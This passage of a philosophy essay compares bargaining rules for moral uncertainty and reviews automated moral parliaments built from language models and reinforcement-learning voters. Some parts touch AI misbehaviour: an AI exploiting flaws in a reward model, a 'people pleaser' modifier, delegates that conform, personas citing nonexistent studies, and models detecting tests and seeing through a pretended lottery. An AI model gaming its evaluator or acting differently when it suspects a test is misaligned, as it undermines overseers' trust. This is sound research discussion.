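The theories disagree on both choices. If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, with an average value of 0 on either theory. If she takes the choices together, the utilitarian side can give way on the killing in return for the donation. She then lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories.

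Bostrom's own example has the same structure. His utilitarian delegates win a donation by giving up their influence over evenings and holidays, which they can do only if one negotiation covers all these matters. At the limit, the delegates would bargain once over a complete plan for your life, covering every situation you might face, and no one could work out the result. But any narrower agenda can leave out a trade that both sides would want, and it isn't obvious how much the agenda should include. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem, because its delegates can trade votes only across the motions before them. Newberry and Ord want people to choose the motions by common sense instead of trying to include every possible one. That is reasonable advice for a person, but it lets whoever draws up the agenda decide whether Jenny gets 9 or 0.

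Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more definite answer, which they call decisionism. Under decisionism, your options are the plans you are able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should. Nobody can decide now on a plan for the rest of their life, so such a plan is not an option. This handles Jenny's case well, but if the donation came up unexpectedly a month later, she would be back to tossing coins. Two people with identical beliefs could also have different duties because one is better at planning ahead.

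According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, maximising expected choiceworthiness has no such problem as long as the theories treat the two issues as separate. With a one-for-one exchange rate, the utilitarian view favours the extinction donation by 19 and common sense opposes it by 1, and the numbers are reversed for the killing. Jenny gets the good combination either way. But the comparison needs a scale that covers both choices. If you rescale the theories separately for each choice, so that each theory's best option is worth 1 and its worst 0, both choices become ties. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the rule with rescaled scores has a small-worlds problem too. To avoid it, you would have to rescale over a much wider set of options and specify that set.

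### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns the kind of compromise the formula favours. James wants to do as much good as he can with a fixed budget, but is unsure whether to spend it on poverty or animal welfare. Many people in his position feel drawn to splitting the money. If each dollar does as much good as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness can't justify this preference, because either giving everything to one cause is best or every division is equally good. Under Nash bargaining, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, James should divide the money in proportion to his credences.

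The formula also ranks that division equally with tossing a coin, weighted by his credences, to decide which cause gets the whole budget. This is because the ranking depends only on the expected value on each theory, which is the same for both options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they wouldn't be, the formula recommends splitting but doesn't capture why it appeals to them.

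Largely because of this objection and Jenny's case, the 2019 preprint tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least the rescaled form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The abstract of the 2023 working paper gives the same conclusion. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 instead calls it an open question which of the two is better.

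Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different model, in which each theory has a representative who owns a share of your money equal to your credence in the theory. If the representatives disagree, each spends their own share as they like, so the money is split unless they find a deal that benefits them. This explains why James would start from a division of the money. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because his representatives would still be indifferent if someone offered to replace their shares with a weighted coin toss.

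The model does well when the default is wasteful. Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which favours funding contraception. If she splits her savings evenly between them, the two donations cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues give spending all the money on fertility a score of 10 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the anti-natalist one, with the signs reversed for contraception. Spending it all on bed nets against malaria scores 3 on both. With the even split as the default, the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

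If we change Jane's credences to 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in anti-natalism, the same beliefs lead to four different budgets.

| Rule | Fertility | Contraception | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each theory spends its share | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining from those shares, equal exponents | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness, one-for-one | 0% | 0% | 100% |

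The utilitarian representative has the larger share and would come out slightly ahead without a deal, so she can insist on some money for fertility. Using credences as exponents would raise what she gets from 12% to 17%.

The property model also limits how much you must give up for a demanding theory that you think is improbable. Suppose George could use his money to buy his dream car or to save a child's life. He mostly believes that giving it away is admirable but optional, and has a little credence in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which he must give. Donating is permissible on both views and keeping the money may be gravely wrong, so a rule that weighs the risk of wrongdoing favors giving everything. Under the property model, he has to give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. Whether this is an advantage depends on what you think of Singer's argument.

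### What people choose as a compromise

Most of these arguments rest on what philosophers find intuitive. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked members of the public to choose between options favoured by a sum and options favoured by a Nash product. Participants imagined a health department considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has a much larger product.

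Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101, and found that the two rules disagreed in only 162. They tested 18 of these 162 in four settings, such as waiting times and years of life, with three answers for each scenario in each setting, or 216 per condition. Each condition had 102 participants. Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both.

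Participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers and the option with the highest sum in 37. Guessing would give about 72 each. With charts, participants chose the Nash option between 145 and 165 times and the highest-sum option between 24 and 38 times. The charts seem to have helped with basic understanding, because without them participants picked the option that both rules favoured only 56 times out of 132. Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal outcomes. Participants favoured the product at every size of penalty for which the two rules disagreed, so a dislike of inequality, at least as they modelled it, doesn't fully explain the preference.

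This is good evidence about how people think a community should share benefits, but weaker evidence about moral uncertainty. All the groups were the same size, so the experiment didn't test the use of credences as exponents. More importantly, a group that gets $1 while its neighbours get $101 has grounds for complaint, but it isn't clear that you have been unfair to anyone if you act against a moral theory that turns out to be false.

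## Running a moral parliament inside an AI system

A computer could run the delegates' debate, which a person has to imagine. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) suggested building an automated moral parliament into powerful AI systems. Parts of the system would submit their decisions to the parliament, which would judge what to do by drawing on the ethical beliefs of several groups of people.

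One reason Hendrycks and Mazeika give for using a moral parliament is that a single standard is easy to exploit. If an AI learns to act by getting high scores from a second AI that stands in for human values, it may find actions that score well only because of a flaw in the second AI. Several delegates with different theories should be harder to fool, and less likely to leave out something that matters morally. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest that an unsure delegate could ask people for help, and that a parliament could restrain a rogue AI more quickly than a person could. It can't do both at once, because waiting for people would remove its advantage in speed. The AI will still follow bad decisions if the delegates misrepresent their theories or the designers leave out a theory that matters.

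### A parliament built from chatbots

In *Automated Parliaments* (2023), Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a moral parliament for language models and tested one part of it. The delegates are a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by moral rules) and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do). Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory. Each delegate's answer goes around the circle until every other delegate has edited it.

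Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people on a desert island who have to share a little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian replaces this with shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The result is sensible, but it no longer includes the deontologist's equal shares.

The modifiers would learn by trial and error, earning rewards for edits that fit their own theory and for edits that all the evaluators score highly. They would also get a bonus for producing the leading answer, but only if their own evaluator scored it above a threshold. Without that condition, a modifier might become a "people pleaser". Ouwerx and colleagues don't settle how to stop a deontological modifier from endorsing a killing to score well with the other evaluators, or from adding that the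 previous answer is immoral and replacing it with its own.

At the end, each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the scores by the credences and picks the answer with the highest total. This step maximises expected choiceworthiness, although Ouwerx and colleagues describe delegates who expect proportional chances voting in their introduction. They list maximising expected choiceworthiness as an alternative that is difficult to automate, but their own system automates a version of it.

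The difference can change the outcome. In the earlier example with 70% credence in T1, this rule picks A, while delegates who bargain from the lottery under the Nash formula pick C. The scoring also assumes that a point means the same on every theory, although the parliament was meant to work without such a common scale. But the scoring does prevent fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence can't change an answer's total by more than 0.01. It also can't produce voting cycles among a fixed set of answers, though Ouwerx and colleagues worry that it might.

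They tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers, and the scores people had chosen for each answer on the three theories. Each chatbot then scored 20 new answers on all three theories. For comparison, each also gave the 20 answers a single score, without seeing any examples. The table shows the total squared error against the scores people had chosen.

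| Chatbot | One score per answer | Three scores per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64% |

The baseline was weak because one number had to match three different targets. One of the 40 examples, the answer that lying is acceptable to prevent harm, has targets of 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The best single score is their average, 0.43, which still leaves a total squared error of 0.53, however well the chatbot understands the theories. Since only the three-score version came with examples, the test also can't separate the benefit of the examples from that of separate scores.

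The remaining errors come to about 0.22 to 0.25 for each of the 60 scores. In the same example with 60% credence in T1, C's lead over A would be only 0.06 on this scale, so errors of that size could easily reverse the choice. The target scores are also doubtful. Three near-identical answers in favour of lying to prevent harm have deontology scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.3. An answer that rejects the death penalty gets a perfect 1 for deontology, although Kant, the most famous deontologist, defended executing murderers.

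### Voting on runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, had already run complete votes between theories in a much simpler setting. In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their agent moves around a small grid where a trolley is heading for a group of one to ten people. It can flip a switch so that the trolley hits one bystander instead. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes.

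Their first scheme, Nash voting, gives each theory a voter with a fixed budget. At every step, each voter uses some of its budget to vote for or against each action. The system multiplies each vote by the credence in that voter's theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to get the best result for its own theory. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to the Nash bargaining solution, since the voters don't make deals.

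With a single trolley, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X, because both voters used their whole budget on that one decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the voters one budget for two trolleys in a row, the voters saved some of it if the first choice had low stakes, and the result began to depend on X. Jenny's two choices showed the same advantage of settling several decisions together.

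A second test added a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is above two, diverting the trolley avoids the result each theory considers worst, but Nash voting almost never chose to divert it. The stronger side had no reason to compromise, as in open plurality voting. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the voters without telling them which of three theories they faced, and the agent sometimes chose the compromise. This gives some support to Bostrom's idea that delegates will compromise if they can't be sure of winning.

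Their other scheme, variance voting, has no tactical voting. It rescales the theories' scores to have the same average variance, weights them by credence and adds them up, much like the rescaled form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Its choice changed with the stakes in the single-trolley test, and it chose the compromise when the credences were close.

It failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory would choose it, but adding it often changed the decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing. If five people are on the track and we rescale over this one choice, the agent without the doomsday option flips the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With doomsday, the threshold rises to about 89%, because rescaling to fit the −300 shrinks the difference between one victim and five.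 Abdullah's rat experiments distorted Nash bargaining in a similar way. Removing options that are worse on every theory solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that to more complicated cases. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

An AI shouldn't decide its parliament's votes by a real lottery. Suppose an agent can press a button that shuts down the internet for good. Theories with 99.9% of the credence regard this as a disaster, and a theory with 0.1% favours it. If the agent draws a ballot at every step, it has a 63% chance of pressing the button within a thousand steps. Drawing once, before the agent starts work, would reduce the risk. But the draws would still add up, because many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and an agent would have to draw again whenever its credences changed. This is a strong reason to follow Newberry and Ord and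 only pretend to hold the lottery in an AI parliament.

### Language models as delegates

Ecoffet and Lehman's voters were small networks that could only cast votes. Language models can argue and could negotiate in words, but a model acting as a delegate also has to keep to its moral theory while doing so.

Models seem able to represent one view when the prompt asks for only that one. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models eight pairs of opposing roles, including a Kantian deontologist and a utilitarian, and rated the answers from −2 (fully on one side) to +2 (fully on the other). When a model had only one role, the average ratings for the two sides of each pair differed by 2.9 to 3.9 points, out of a possible four.

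The results were worse when one prompt assigned both roles with equal authority. Across the eight pairs, 45% of answers took one side and 30% offered a compromise, but 35% of those compromises favored one side. Half the answers to ordinary tasks didn't mention any conflict, although the models mentioned it 96% of the time when asked whether the two roles were compatible. Changing how the prompt combined the roles altered the mix of responses about nine times as much as ordinary rewording did. Asking one model to play the whole parliament in a single answer would take little compute, but these results suggest that nobody could tell from the answer whether each theory had received its share of influence. Separate delegates with recorded votes would at least let people check this.

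Separate delegates can still influence one another in ways unrelated to credences. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate how acceptable it is to harm one person for the benefit of more people. Each model answered alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas where the agent harms someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 80% greater in groups. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with less direct harm.

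If delegates drifted like this during a debate, utilitarianism would gain influence without gaining any seats. But the copies had no theories to defend and were told to work towards a shared judgment, so the experiment doesn't show that a model playing a Kantian would drift too. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning starting positions as a next step.

The order in which models speak also affects their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 disputed everyday conflicts from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to conform. Claude and GPT-4.1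 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. But if how readily a delegate gives way depends on its place in the order, 30 delegates out of 100 won't necessarily have 30% of the influence. The circular editing used by Ouwerx and colleagues partly fixes this, because each delegate is the last to edit one of the answers.

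### An ethics panel with a secret ballot

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, comes closer to a working parliament with ADEPT, a system developed at Oxford in which six language-model personas debate a medical dilemma. They make opening statements, reply to one another and then vote in secret. Zohny ran two debates about a shortage of ventilators, with four policies to choose from. Both panels included a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist completed the first panel, and a Kantian and a legal adviser completed the second.

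Both panels voted four to two for ranking patients by prognosis and breaking ties with a lottery that slightly favours health workers and people from deprived areas. But the vote tables in *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the system, show that three of the four continuing members changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist first voted to reassess patients every 48 hours and move ventilators to those with better prospects, then joined the majority in the second debate. The virtue ethicist left the majority and voted for never withdrawing a ventilator for another patient's benefit.

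A delegate can change its vote and still be faithful to its theory. The consequentialist switched after considering lawsuits, distress among staff and lost public trust, which are all consequences. But the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so a delegate could apply its theory correctly to invented facts. Each panel also held only one debate, so some of the changes may be chance variation in what the models wrote.

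ADEPT also leaves out two essential parts of Bostrom's proposal. Every member has one vote, whatever the credence in their view, and members choose from a fixed list without making deals. Zohny suggests that future versions let members bargain and draft new policies. With a secret ballot, though, nobody could check whether a member had kept a promise. This matters because in Newberry and Ord's parliament the compromise can collapse unless promises are binding.

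### Who sets the credences

Someone also has to decide how much credence, and therefore how many seats, each theory gets. Ecoffet and Lehman leave this to the system's designer or to a survey of the people concerned. They show how to train the voters under many different credences, so that the designer can change the credences later without retraining.

A survey of moral views doesn't measure credence. If 60% of people favour utilitarianism, it doesn't follow that utilitarianism has a 60% chance of being true. A parliament that allocates seats according to a survey is a way for people who disagree to share power. That may suit an AI that serves a whole society, but such a parliament needs a defence based on fairness between people as well as one based on moral uncertainty.

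Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences from surveys should also change with the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or one unconscious patient. The survey credences are 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's weight by 0.1 when judging the insulin option, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, or 13% and 87% after rescaling. The weights don't change for the patient option.

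In their example, the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the patient scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, by a score of 1.2 to 0.6.

In a second example, two versions of utilitarianism both prefer the insulin, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3, yet the patient wins. The second version scores the patient by a simple rule about saving lives. The robot can apply that rule reliably, so the second version's weight for the patient rises from 40% to 87%, which gives the patient a total of 2.61 against 2.2 for the insulin. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the combined data.

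It looks more like a reason not to change the credences. Doubt about how long the blockade will last is doubt about the facts, so it doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. A utilitarian delegate can allow for it by giving the insulin a lower score. A parliament would also never choose the patient in the second example, because every delegate would vote for the insulin.

### Whether the delegates are independent

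The argument that a parliament is hard to fool depends on its delegates making different mistakes. If each of three delegates has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a plan, and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they run on the same model and make the same errors, all three miss it one time in ten. In the test by Ouwerx and colleagues, one chatbot supplied the scores for all three theories.

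The delegates a person imagines aren't independent either, since they all come from one mind. This matters less for Bostrom, who wanted to help people act on their own beliefs, not to protect anyone from those beliefs. Hendrycks and Mazeika want the parliament to act as a safeguard, so a blind spot shared by the delegates is a serious weakness for them.

Using models from different companies to represent the theories should help. In the simultaneous debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, pairs of models gave the same first verdict in only 53% to 66% of cases. But a theory may lose influence because the model representing it is easily persuaded. Designers could rotate the models between theories and check whether the decision changes.

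### Whether the delegates can believe in a lottery

Imaginary delegates can't find out that the lottery is a pretence, but a language model may have learned about it in training, since both Bostrom's post and Newberry and Ord's report are public. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite several studies in which models could tell that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Recognising a test is similar enough to seeing through a false lottery to make the pretence unreliable, and the bargaining stops once a majority of delegates know that the lottery isn't real.

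Designers have more control over small networks like Ecoffet and Lehman's, which have no information beyond their inputs and what they learned in training. The designers could hold real lotteries in simulation, where a bad draw does no harm, and count votes by plurality once the system is in use. The networks would keep voting as they had learned to, without needing any belief about the voting rule. But such networks can't read a new moral problem and argue about it, which is the reason for using language models.

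The other solution is to calculate the deal rather than have delegates negotiate it. Evaluators would score each option under each theory, and an ordinary program would apply a bargaining formula such as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's. Nobody would have to deceive delegates, and delegates couldn't break their promises. The result would still depend on the accuracy of the scores and on the disagreement point the designers choose.
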